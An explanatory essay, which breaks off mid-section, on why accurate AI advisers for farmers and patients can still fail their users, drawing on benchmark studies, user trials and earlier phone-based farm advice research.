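# When accurate AI answers the wrong question for the people it serves

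## How a correct answer can fail to help

An AI adviser is a program that answers questions about practical matters, such as a sick crop or a fever, in ordinary language. Most new ones run on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text how to produce such replies. A correct answer can leave the person who asked no better off, so counting how often an adviser is right is not enough to judge it. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, gives the example of a farmer in Kenya who has had a bad year. She speaks to a chat app in Kikuyu and photographs her maize leaves. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars feed on maize, but recommends a chemical spray she can't afford.

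Unlike Pethe's hypothetical farmer, John Wambua is a real farmer in Machakos County, Kenya, and he told China Daily (2026) that an app of this kind had "greatly helped" him. It diagnosed fall armyworm within 20 seconds and listed possible treatments, and it also saves him the cost of calling an agronomist to test how acid his soil is. The soil test is the clearer gain, because he used to need an agronomist for it. What the diagnosis added depends on what he would have believed or done without the app, and many Kenyan farmers already know this pest by sight. In 2018, for *Spread and impact of fall armyworm*, De Groote, Kimenju and colleagues (2020) showed pictures of three insect pests to 1,439 maize farmers across the country, and 82% identified fall armyworm. In the dry zones around Machakos, between 85% and 94% did. In Trans-Nzoia County, 99% of 257 farmers could identify it, according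 to *Assessment of maize yield losses due to the effect of fall armyworm*. Picking an insect out of a set of pictures is easier than working out what made a hole in a leaf, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warns in its *Fall Armyworm Early Action Policy Guide* that farmers sometimes confuse this pest's damage with that of others. Still, the app's correct diagnosis would tell many users something they already knew.

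The people in question are mostly smallholders, farmers who work a small plot, usually a few hectares at most, mainly with family labour. Those who grow maize typically have less than two hectares, sow saved seed and buy very little fertiliser or pesticide, according to *How to Manage Fall Armyworm* (Hruska, 2018). Their outside advice has traditionally come from extension services, which usually send agents to share farming advice and research findings. These services have too few agents to visit every farmer. Pethe puts Kenya's ratio of agents to farmers at about one to 5,000, while *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), relying on a government document from 2012, puts it below one to 1,000.

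This is why an adviser on the phone is appealing, and the idea is much older than chatbots. It belongs to ICT4D (information and communication technology for development), the long line of projects that use computers or phones to reduce poverty. Broadcasters tried something similar before that. Pethe remembers *Krishi Darshan*, a weekly programme on Indian television in the 1980s and 1990s, which sent the same advice to millions of farmers, most of it too general for anyone to act on.

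A language model can tailor what it tells each farmer. Researchers study whether that helps in two very different ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare AI systems without involving users. A randomised trial assigns people or villages at random to receive a service or not, so that researchers can attribute later differences to the service. A benchmark can establish that advice is accurate. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "accurate" information from "relevant" information, which fits the farmer's language, logistics and finances. The spray recommendation was accurate in this sense but irrelevant to that farmer.

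### From answer to outcome

An answer improves someone's life only if it is correct, it bears on a decision that is still open, the user understands and trusts it, the user can act on it, and acting on it brings a benefit.

Fall armyworm shows why a correct answer needs to arrive while the farmer can still act on it. The caterpillars burrow into the whorl, the funnel of young leaves at the top of the plant, where sprays often fail to reach them. *The Effect of Wood Ash and Soil Applications* adds that spraying may work even less well when the farmer discovers the infestation late. Hruska advises farmers to start a week after planting, crushing the egg masses and picking off young larvae before they get deep into the plant. The same accurate statement about a field is therefore very useful early in the season but of little use once the larvae have settled in.

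A trial of medical chatbots has shown that people can misunderstand or distrust an answer for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Farmers also have reason to be suspicious, because much of the advice they get comes from shops that sell pesticides and fertiliser, and Pethe points out that these dealers earn money from what they recommend. Farmers may suspect that an app that names a product also profits from the sale.

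Pethe's farmer gets stuck when it is time to act, and some designers have plainly treated that step as part of the problem. In IANS's *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (2026), the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, describes a tool for women farmers in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. A farmer points her phone at a diseased leaf, and the tool names the disease and offers an insecticide for 25 rupees from the local cooperative. She can then order it by pressing a button. Banga was describing a product rather than reporting a trial, so his account doesn't prove that the tool works.

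Spraying also looks unlikely to pay for itself, even for a farmer with money. Hruska judges that insecticide is probably not worth its cost to African smallholders who grow maize. FAO explains that maize plants recover from a lot of leaf damage, losses are often nearer 10% than 20%, and the grain sells for little. One calculation for Malawi put the sensible limit on spending at 7 dollars per hectare. *Impact of Spodoptera frugiperda* (Agbodzavu, Nanga and colleagues, 2024) reports field trials in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo in which two rounds of spraying cost between 65 and 113 dollars per hectare. The chemical made up less than half of that, and labour and water most of the rest. The spray killed larvae but did not raise yields significantly, and in the best case the farmer would only have got the money back.

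So Pethe's farmer may have been lucky that she couldn't afford it.

That conclusion is not certain. The farmers whom De Groote and colleagues interviewed estimated that they lost about a third of their crop, and at that rate a spray that worked could be a bargain. But their estimate comes from group discussions, and people who judge by leaf damage tend to overestimate harvest losses. The trial plots are better evidence, but they had fertiliser and plenty of rain, both of which help maize recover, and a dry field in Machakos may have neither. Which treatment pays best also varies within Kenya. *Economic performance of Parasitoid-Based Biological Control for Fall Armyworm* compares 403 households across five farming zones and finds that releasing tiny wasps that attack the pest's eggs brought higher net benefits than pesticide in three zones and made no detectable difference in the other two.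 An adviser that recommends one treatment to the whole country will therefore be wrong about what pays in some places, even when its information about the insect is correct.

Information about armyworm can still help farmers. In Rwanda, a campaign of village rallies, radio drama and phone messages taught farmers to check their fields early, weed, and plant other crops among the maize. *Fall armyworm campaign boosts maize yield by a third* (2022) reports a survey of 720 smallholders in which those the campaign reached had yields 10% to 34% higher than the others, depending on the channel. This is an association, and farmers who attend rallies might have done well anyway. But the campaign plausibly helped, because a household can do most of what the campaign taught with its own labour.

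A little arithmetic shows why the weak links matter so much. The figures here are made up for illustration. Suppose an adviser is correct 95% of the time. Half of its correct answers bear on a decision that is still open; the user understands and trusts 60% of those; and of the answers that get this far, the user can afford to act on 40%. Each figure is a conditional probability, which means that it applies only to the answers that survived the step before, and so the chance of an answer surviving all four steps is the product:

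0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.114

That is about one answer in nine, before anyone has asked whether acting pays. Now let the developer improve one thing at a time.

| | Correct | Bears on an open decision | Understood and trusted | Affordable | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.114 |
| More accurate model | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.119 |
| More affordable advice | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.171 |

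Removing four-fifths of the model's errors barely changes the result, and even a perfect model would only reach 0.12. A 10% improvement in any of the four figures raises the product by 10%, but accuracy has almost no room left to improve, whereas affordability could still rise by a factor of two and a half. In this example affordability is the *binding constraint*, the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome most. A developer could loosen it without handing out money, by having the model recommend that the farmer pick off the larvae by hand.

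The product counts a wrong answer as worth nothing, but a wrong answer can do harm. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, and that users believe and can afford wrong answers as often as right ones. The more accurate model then adds 0.0048 + 0.0048*k* to the expected gain, and the more affordable advice adds 0.057 − 0.003*k*, since it also helps people to act on mistakes. The two are equal when *k* is about 6.7, and above that the more accurate model adds more. For advice to pick caterpillars off a leaf, *k* is surely far below 6.7, but for advice on the dose of a drug it could easily be higher.

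### The error of the third kind

Statisticians call a correct answer that has no bearing on what the user needs to decide an error of the third kind. The first two kinds are seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957) added the third in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, defining it as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". Kimball, who worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, drew most of the examples from experience.

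In one example, a researcher telephones a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlation coefficients (numbers that measure how closely two quantities move together) are really equal. The friend correctly names the standard method for correlations that come from separate sets of data. When they later meet at a seminar, the researcher thanks the statistician, who is horrified to learn that both correlations came from the same observations and had one variable in common, so the problem needed a different test. Neither had wanted to take the time on the phone to find out what the other was doing.

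The thank-you at the seminar should worry anyone who builds an adviser, because a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the adviser solved the right problem. In another of Kimball's cases, an engineer and a statistician both leave the meeting happy, and the mistake surfaces only because one of the engineer's calculations lands far outside a printed table. Kimball also saw that people hear about such errors only when somebody later corrects them, so the known cases must understate the total.

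Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as the probability of having solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. *Dialectical Decision Theory* describes it as solving the "wrong" decision problem, which closely fits the second link of the chain. With the illustrative figures, 5% of answers are false, while 47.5% (0.95 × 0.5) are true but bear on no open decision. A benchmark that checks only for correctness would catch only the false answers.

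Solving the wrong problem is different from two other errors that can look much the same to a disappointed user. If the app mistakes damage from a stem borer, another maize pest, for armyworm damage, it has made a factual error that an entomologist could spot from the photograph. If the app gets the pest right but gives the treatment as a chemical formula, it has explained a correct answer badly, and rewording will fix that. When the app solves the wrong problem, somebody has to find out what the farmer is trying to decide, because neither more entomology nor plainer language will help.

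Kimball mostly blamed poor communication for experts answering the wrong question. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* gives a less flattering explanation, that many statisticians pursue the version of a question that the mathematics can handle. Identifying a pest from a photograph probably tempts developers in the same way, because it has a definite answer, makes a good demonstration, and doesn't require them to consider how much cash the farmer has.

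When mistakes have serious consequences, a rough answer to the right question can be worse than no answer. This seems a fair reason to doubt the statistician John Tukey's well-known saying that an approximate answer to the right question is better than an exact answer to the wrong one. David Hand, another statistician, has "never been entirely convinced" by it.

### The question asked and the decision faced

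The question asked is the wording the user gives the system, and the decision faced is the choice the user has to make among the options available at the time. The two can coincide, as they did for Wambua, who wanted to know how acid his soil was and needed that number. They differed for Pethe's farmer, even though she asked about her options. She had to choose among spraying, picking off larvae, putting ash or soil into the whorls as many smallholders do, and leaving the maize to recover. The right choice depended on her cash, her spare labour and the age of the plants, but the app recommended a spray without accounting for what she could afford.

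People have ordinary reasons for asking something other than what they need to know. Kimball's researchers sometimes hadn't worked out their own ideas yet, assumed the statistician wouldn't follow the details, or didn't want to take up too much time. Kimball's remedy was for the expert to keep asking questions. A chat app can do that, and a single question about what the farmer can spend might have changed the recommendation. But questions take time. Part of what Wambua likes is an instant response, and a farmer standing in a field won't answer a long series of questions.

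The difference also affects what developers count. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that Kisan e-Mitra, the Indian government's chatbot for farmers, has resolved more than 8.2 million queries about benefit payments. That figure counts questions rather than farmers who received money they would otherwise have missed, which is harder to measure.

A developer who wants to measure whether a system helps its users should work in a set order, because an early step can show that the later ones aren't worth starting. The first step, which takes the least effort, is to study what high benchmark scores have concealed, what farmers gained from earlier advice by phone, and why so many technology projects in poor countries failed. The second is to test whether users lack information at all, since a farmer who lacks only cash doesn't need better advice. If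 they do lack information, the developer finds out which decisions they face and chooses among those decisions by the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing without it. The last steps are to write a *specification*, a statement of what the system should do, and to run a trial that measures both *adoption*, whether users take up the recommended practice, and whether the practice leaves them better off.

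## What benchmark scores leave out

The clearest evidence that a correct answer can fail to lead to a good decision comes from medicine, where researchers have tested the same language models with and without a human user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and then choose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance (EMJ, *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could consult any source. Most of the control group used a search engine.

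When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. They did worse at diagnosis than people who used a search engine, who were right more than 40% of the time. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that this difference was statistically meaningful (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

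Mahdi argues that these models already knew so much medicine that teaching them more would hardly help, and that "the problem was interaction with people". This explanation fits the diagnoses, where the score dropped by 60 points once a person was involved, better than it fits the choice of action. The models chose the wrong action 44% of the time on their own, and adding a person lowered the score by only another 12 points. Someone with a terrible headache has to decide whether to go to hospital tonight, and can get that right without knowing what the condition is called. A benchmark that tested only diagnoses would have missed both the models' weakness in choosing an action and their trouble interacting with users.

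According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, users often didn't know what to tell the model, slightly different questions produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. People also tended to mention their symptoms a few at a time, and some ignored a correct diagnosis.

Two participants described the same case of subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told that person to get medical help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could kill a real patient. "Very, very small words make very big differences,"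 Bean told The New York Times, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The messages also differed in the facts they gave, since only the first said that the headache came on suddenly. The second user left this out without knowing that it mattered. A doctor would want to know how fast the pain started, but the model gave advice without that information.

Nobody in this trial was ill, which could bias the results in either direction. A real patient can check whether their neck is stiff, but doesn't have a doctor's written summary of the symptoms to copy from.

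### Do newer models do better?

Bean's team used leading models from late 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and human participants, so we don't know how large the gap is today, and the 34.5% figure may be out of date.

The closest thing to a repeat uses scripted patients. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and, in July 2026, sent them to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one case, the patient is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin dose, which could mean a life-threatening emergency. All three models answered the opening message with home-care advice for an upset stomach, and none asked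 about long-term illness or regular medication. Across the four cases, nine of the twelve first replies gave home-care advice.

The researchers then added a short instruction that mentioned no particular disease but told the models to ask first about whatever was most likely to change the urgency of the case. With it, none of the twelve first replies gave home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. The instruction got the models to ask questions, but not always the right ones. The four cases were picked to show the problem and run once per model, so the test is more a demonstration than a measurement. It does suggest that newer models still have the failure seen in the headache case, and that developers can fix part of it with little effort.

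Doctors have long depended on this kind of questioning. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final one.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial that offered 5,960 American adults, through the Google Health App, either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an assistant that guides people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians also rated their conversations as more comprehensive than those with the plain chatbot, and about as safe. So the way a system runs a conversation seems to matter apart from what the model knows. But participants rated their own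 preparation straight after the chat, and people can feel well served when they weren't, as Kimball's grateful researcher did. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind works better than preparing with pen and paper.

Newer systems still misjudge urgency when researchers test them alone. In one test that Hua and colleagues describe, ChatGPT Health recommended care within a day or two for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. Some of this may come from the test itself. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that the failure rate of five models from early 2026 depended partly on whether cases were presented as exam questions or as messages a patient might write. A benchmark can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

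### Picking from a list of advice

Bean's participants were acting out a case, but small-business owners in Kenya had their own money at stake. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a five-month experiment with 640 of them. They randomly gave some owners access to a business adviser that ran on GPT-4, then compared revenues and profits. They detected no average effect. But businesses that were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those that were doing well may have done over 15% better.

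If the two groups were the same size, those effects would average to a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to tell from chance in a few hundred small businesses whose takings go up and down. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the adviser was harmless.

The two groups differed in which pieces of advice the owners chose to carry out. Differences in their questions, or in the advice they received, don't appear to account for the result. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues reportedly blamed the losses on the harder tasks that weaker businesses brought to the adviser, but they dropped that explanation from the published paper.

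The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effects. The researchers randomised access to the adviser, but the owners chose which suggestions to follow, and the researchers have already changed their explanation once. The explanation does fit the medical trial, where users struggled to tell good advice from bad. The HBS AI Institute asks whether someone who gets five ideas from an AI and picks the wrong one is better off than they would be without AI. Owners who already run a business well are probably better at picking which ideas to follow.

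The chain in the previous section treated each answer as a single piece of advice. When a reply contains several, a benchmark can give it full marks for including the right one, but the user still has to pick it out. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably offer fewer bad suggestions, but no later trial seems to have tested whether this is enough to protect the weaker businesses.

### How farm benchmarks work

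Farm benchmarks mostly score the text of a reply. The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a project with funding from the Gates Foundation, supported five groups of organisations that built AI advisers for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* describes the project's "golden" set of 114 questions and answers. Agronomists chose some of the questions and wrote all the reference answers. The other questions were common ones among 28,896 that users had asked. The team then put the questions to several language models, and agronomists rated the replies for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility.

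All the models got very high marks, with no statistically significant differences between them. This is reassuring, but it doesn't help a developer much in choosing a model. The team also found it hard to write nontrivial questions with one correct answer. The right answer often depends on what the farmer grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser is already on it, and which inputs the farmer can find and afford. Someone writing a fixed question has to leave these details out or make them up.

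The golden questions were also in written English, while many farmers spoke to the advisers in Hindi or Swahili. Software had to transcribe and translate their words before the language model could use them. In one case, this process changed a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" to "mosquitoes", and the adviser searched for the wrong thing. Pethe's farmer, who spoke Kikuyu, might have had more trouble. The project's best speech recognition for Kikuyu worked very well, but the results were much poorer once the team combined it with machine translation.

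Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, built a stricter test. They work at Digital Green, a non-profit whose chatbot took part in AIEP. They grouped similar questions from farmers and started with the roughly 20% of question types that account for 70% of the traffic. Experts corrected a model's answers to these, and the team broke each corrected answer into "golden facts", which are single instructions with the details needed to carry them out, such as putting 60 kg of urea per hectare on rice 21 days after transplanting. From 11,966 answers they got 110,723 facts, about nine per answer.

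To score a new reply, they break it up in the same way and compare the two lists. *Recall* is the share of the golden facts that appear in the reply, and *precision* is the share of the reply's facts that appear among the golden ones. A single number called F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the golden answer has nine facts and the reply has six, three of which match, then recall is 3/9, precision is 3/6, and F1 is 0.4.

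GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, started with a recall of 26.2% and a precision of 64.3%. Extra training on the golden facts raised its recall to 50.3% and lowered its precision to 53.3%, which raised F1 from 37.2% to 51.8%. Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they think leaving out a dose or a safety warning is riskier than adding a slightly imprecise tip. Four agronomists compared replies from both versions side by side and preferred the retrained model in 203 of 308 cases.

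After the Kenyan trial, I'd expect a developer to be more cautious about this trade.

 

The retrained models put about 40% more facts into each reply, and nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's facts after retraining weren't on the golden list. Those extra facts may well be true, but the farmer has to sort through them. An agronomist is a poor stand-in for a farmer who can't quickly see which facts matter.

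The team also scores *relevance*, which is mainly how well a reply addresses the question asked. The scorer has only that question, so it can't account for a farmer who has no cash or has already missed the planting date. "Actionable" has a similarly narrow meaning. An instruction to apply 120 kg of urea counts as actionable because it is specific, even if the farmer can't afford the urea.

Scores were lowest for decisions that depend most on circumstances. The retrained model's F1 averaged 61.1% for irrigation but 44.6% for when to harvest, and 22.7% for when to harvest vegetables, though these figures come from small numbers of questions. The best harvest date depends on the variety, the weather and the market, and a fixed list of facts accounts for these poorly. A low score might mean the model is wrong, or the golden answer doesn't suit the case.

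A chatbot can avoid some of this by asking questions. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a chatbot for Indian grape and onion growers that collects missing details before it answers, and reports an accuracy of 97.53%. For a question about irrigating grapes, the details are the state, season, seed variety and soil testing. None of the published examples includes the farmer's money or labour, so the chatbot could collect every listed detail and still recommend something the farmer can't afford or doesn't have the labour to do.

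### What farmers did with the advice

AIEP also had the research firm 60 Decibels survey more than 800 smallholders about the advisers, and the farmers liked them. They rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the advisers. The net promoter score is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less. The advisers averaged 60, compared with 26 for digital farm services generally in Kenya and 40 in Bihar.

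But of the farmers who hadn't applied the advice, half said they couldn't get the inputs or couldn't afford to act. This figure can't be used directly for affordability in the chain, because it leaves out farmers who did apply the advice, but it does show that affordability is a common obstacle beyond Pethe's example. A third of farmers said the information wasn't easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. Typical smallholders probably find it harder still, since 30% of the people surveyed had a degree or similar qualification.

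The table sets these tests against the five links of the chain.

| Test | Correct | Bears on an open decision | Understood and trusted | User can act | Brings a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions, rated by agronomists | Yes | Experts' guess | Experts' guess | Experts' guess | No |
| Golden facts | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Medical trial with users | Yes | Set by the scenario | Yes | No | No |
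| Survey of 800 farmers | No | Farmers' opinion | Farmers' opinion | Farmers' opinion | No |
| Kenyan business trial | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately | Yes |

A benchmark could cover the second link if its designers started from a decision, as some weather researchers have done. The AIEP team doesn't expect benchmarks to cover the rest. In its view, benchmarks measure progress in the underlying technology, and developers also need human ratings, user surveys and eventually rigorous evaluations such as randomised trials. Several of the project's partners are preparing to measure the effect on yields and livelihoods.

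A small study in Pakistan shows how much can depend on the way accurate information reaches people. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of soil sensors on two farms in Punjab, a commercial sugarcane field and a university vegetable plot. For the first 15 days, the researchers only watched how two managers and three workers made their decisions. For the next 15, the five could see the sensor readings on a web dashboard in Urdu. For the last 15, they got the same information from a WhatsApp chatbot, which explained in text or voice what the readings meant and what to do.

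The managers opened the dashboard now and then, and one worker never opened it, complaining that "the random numbers make no sense to me". They used the chatbot nearly every day. One manager put off watering the sugarcane because the chatbot reported that the soil was moist enough. The comparison is loose because there were so few people, the dashboard always came first, one worker left partway through, and the chatbot sent unprompted alerts, which would lead people to check their phones more often.

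The chatbot warned a worker on the vegetable plot that the soil was very acidic and suggested lime or neem oil. The advice had been made easy to follow, but the worker couldn't afford the treatment. The worker still told the researchers that the advice was "solid and correct".

### What benchmarks are good for

The worker was only partly right. Lime does make soil less acid, but neem oil treats pests and fungi, not acid soil. An agronomist marking the reply would probably have caught this error, which a satisfied user missed. Ali and colleagues tested the chatbot's accuracy on 99 made-up questions and report that over 90% of its answers were correct, but they used other AI models as the judges. A good benchmark checks answers against expert knowledge, and user satisfaction and heavy use can't replace that check, because clear and affordable advice is of little use if it is usually wrong.

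Benchmarks are also quick and cheap. A developer can run a question set on a new model the day it appears and again after every change, whereas the Oxford trial needed 1,298 people and its results came out more than a year after the models it tested were released. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes teams that tested their systems repeatedly with simulated users, programs that play the part of a patient. A diabetes and lifestyle coach in Kenya, running on ChatGPT, kept to its permitted role in 40% of scenarios in the first round and 95% by the fourth. In India, a system that screens people for enrolment in a programme at first wrongly accepted 4 of 18 cases that were ineligible or needed a referral, and later none of 14. The Kenyan team kept adding scenarios in response to failures, so its rounds aren't strictly comparable, but the purpose was to find and fix failures.

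Another reason to keep benchmarks is that they can reveal rare, dangerous errors without a trial on patients. Suppose that one answer in 500 recommends a harmful dose. There is about a 30% chance (0.998^600) that no such answer would appear in a trial with 600 conversations. A set of 5,000 questions would produce about ten, and nobody would get hurt. Singh and colleagues checked replies to 200 pesticide questions for contradictions with the golden facts, and found about six from the original models and three from the retrained system. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports major safety errors from all three models it covers, including GPT-5.5, on a fixed set of questions about breathing problems.

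A bad benchmark score is more informative than a good one. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. A developer can reject a model that fails these tests, but still has to test a passing model with real users to find out whether it helps them.

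## What farmers gained from advice by phone

Researchers were testing advice by phone call, text message and video on farmers well before language models existed. Developers can use the results to set realistic initial expectations. Farmers use a good service and come to trust it, and a few in every hundred change what they buy because of it. Harvests rise by perhaps 4%, although the evidence is also compatible with no gain. But a text message costs about a cent, so a gain too small for most trials to detect can still be worth the money.

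### A voice line for cotton farmers

Avaaj Otalo, a voice service in the Indian state of Gujarat, worked much like today's farm chatbots. A farmer called a toll-free number and recorded a question, and an agronomist recorded an answer. Callers could also listen to other farmers' questions and answers. Once a week, the service called farmers with advice on the weather and their crops. Farmers could use it without reading, which mattered because those in the trial averaged about four years of schooling.

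In *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2020) tested the service for two years in 40 villages, with 1,200 households that grew cotton and owned a mobile phone. A scratch-card lottery split the households into three groups of 400. One group got free access. Another got free access plus a training session of about two and a half hours each year, in case farmers wouldn't trust advice that came only by phone. The control group got neither. The training made so little difference that Cole and Fernando mostly report the first two groups together.

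These farmers did seem to lack information. At the start, the control group could answer only 32% of 44 basic questions about farming. *The Value of Advice* (Cole and Fernando, 2012), an early paper on the same trial, reported that almost all the farmers grew Bt cotton, a type that resists bollworms, but only 45% knew which pests it resists. Most were still buying pesticides meant mainly for bollworms, while other insects did most of the damage. The researchers also checked 36 local dealers and found that they often recommended products that no longer worked against the main pests.

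Nearly 90% of farmers with access to the service called at least once, and 40% asked a question. The average farmer made 22 calls and spent almost seven hours on the service over the two years, more than half of it listening to the weekly messages. On a ten-point scale, their trust in advice by phone rose from under 1 to over 6. They were 66 percentage points more likely than the control group to say they used information from a phone in deciding how to farm.

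Farmers' practices changed much less. Cole and Fernando's agronomist scored each farmer's choices of seed, pesticide and fertiliser on whether they matched good practice, and the researchers combined the scores into an index for each crop. The cotton index rose by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move a farmer from the median to about the 55th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. Part of the rise came from seed choice, as the share of farmers using one recommended variety went up by about 6 percentage points. Cole and Fernando detected no change for wheat or cumin.

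This result is an increase of 0.125 standard deviations on an index, not a 12.5% higher chance of adopting the recommended technologies. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*, a summary from a network of researchers who run such trials, makes the result sound bigger than it is by describing farmers as "12.5 percent more likely" to adopt them.

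The result is also fragile. If a service does nothing and researchers test twenty outcomes, about one will look like a success at the usual 5% threshold. Cole and Fernando tested many outcomes, and the change in cotton practices falls well short of the threshold once they correct for this. They didn't fix their analysis in advance, partly because they couldn't know what farmers would ask about.

They also had to rely mostly on what farmers told the surveyors, and people who have had two years of free advice may want to be polite about it. Cole and Fernando have some evidence against this. The service never gave prices, and farmers with access were no more likely than the others to say they got price information by phone. Farmers' reports of calling the line also closely matched the computer's records. This is reassuring, but some farmers may still have named the recommended seed when they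 had planted another.

The estimated gain in cotton yield was 3 kg per acre (standard error 14 kg), on a starting yield of 695 kg. The estimated gain in profit was 1,900 rupees (standard error 3,500), on a starting figure of 136,000. Neither gain is distinguishable from zero, though farmers with access to the phone advice spent about 8% more on inputs, mainly seed and irrigation.

### The early results looked better

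Cole and Fernando's 2012 results came from phone surveys of 798 of the farmers and covered the first months of the service. Farmers with access were more likely to buy imidacloprid, a pesticide that works on the sap-sucking insects that were their main problem. They had also cut spending on monocrotophos, an older chemical that the World Health Organization classes as highly hazardous, by about 20%. They seemed to be sowing nearly 50% more cumin, which pays well but often fails.

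The cumin result had weakened by the second round of phone calls. In the final paper, which covers the whole sample and both years, imidacloprid use is still up by about 6 points, but neither the overall index of pesticide practices nor the one for cumin changed detectably. The main finding became seed choice, which the early paper could not have measured because the farmers had sown their cotton before the service began.

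Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) stated in *Realizing the potential of digital development*, a review in *Science*, that Avaaj Otalo had raised farmers' incomes by more than it cost. The final paper on Avaaj Otalo, published a year later, doesn't establish that. A developer who gets encouraging survey results after one season should expect some of them to shrink.

### Useless advice or a noisy harvest?

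The trial may have shown no yield gain because the advice made no difference, or because the trial was too small to detect one.

The figures for cotton imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 25 kg per acre to a gain of 31 kg, or about −3.5% to +4.4% of the starting yield. So a gain of 10% is very unlikely, but a gain of 3% or 4% is still possible. Cole and Fernando describe their trial as less sensitive than this, calculating from their baseline data that they could reliably detect only a gain of 11.5% or more. That figure seems to assume a single survey after the service began. They ran two and adjusted for each farmer's earlier yield, which made the final estimate about twice as precise.

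A gain of 10% was never likely, though, because so few farmers changed what they did. Suppose a very good recommended seed raises yields by 20%, and 6 farmers in 100 switch to it. The average yield then rises by 1.2%, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect. Both explanations are therefore partly right, because most farmers didn't change their practices and the trial couldn't detect what the others gained.

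Harvests also vary with each year's rain, and farmers' own estimates of their yields are rough. The control group lived in the same villages and could have heard the advice second-hand, which would hide some of the benefit. The advice seems to have spread outside the trial, since participants' friends reported losing less of their cotton to pests if they knew more farmers with access to it. But when Cole and Fernando allow for such talk among the participants, the estimated gain rises only from 3 kg to 5 kg.

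The estimates can't rule out a loss. Farmers with access spent about 1,850 rupees more on inputs, and their crops had been bringing in about 161,000 rupees, so the value of the harvest had to rise by just over 1% to cover the extra spending. The profit estimate is slightly positive, but advice that persuades farmers to buy better seed and more water can leave them poorer even if their yields go up.

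### What farmers would pay

After two years, the researchers began selling nine-month subscriptions to the service. They offered some farmers a subscription at a randomly chosen price, which the farmers could accept or refuse. They asked the others for the most they would pay, then drew a price at random and sold the subscription at that price to anyone who had bid more. Farmers have no reason to bid low under this rule, because a lower bid can't reduce the price and might lose them the subscription.

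The average farmer would pay about $2 for a period of service that cost about $7 to provide. Among farmers in the trial who got a fixed offer, about 85% accepted at 40 rupees (67 cents), but 7% did at 240 rupees ($4).

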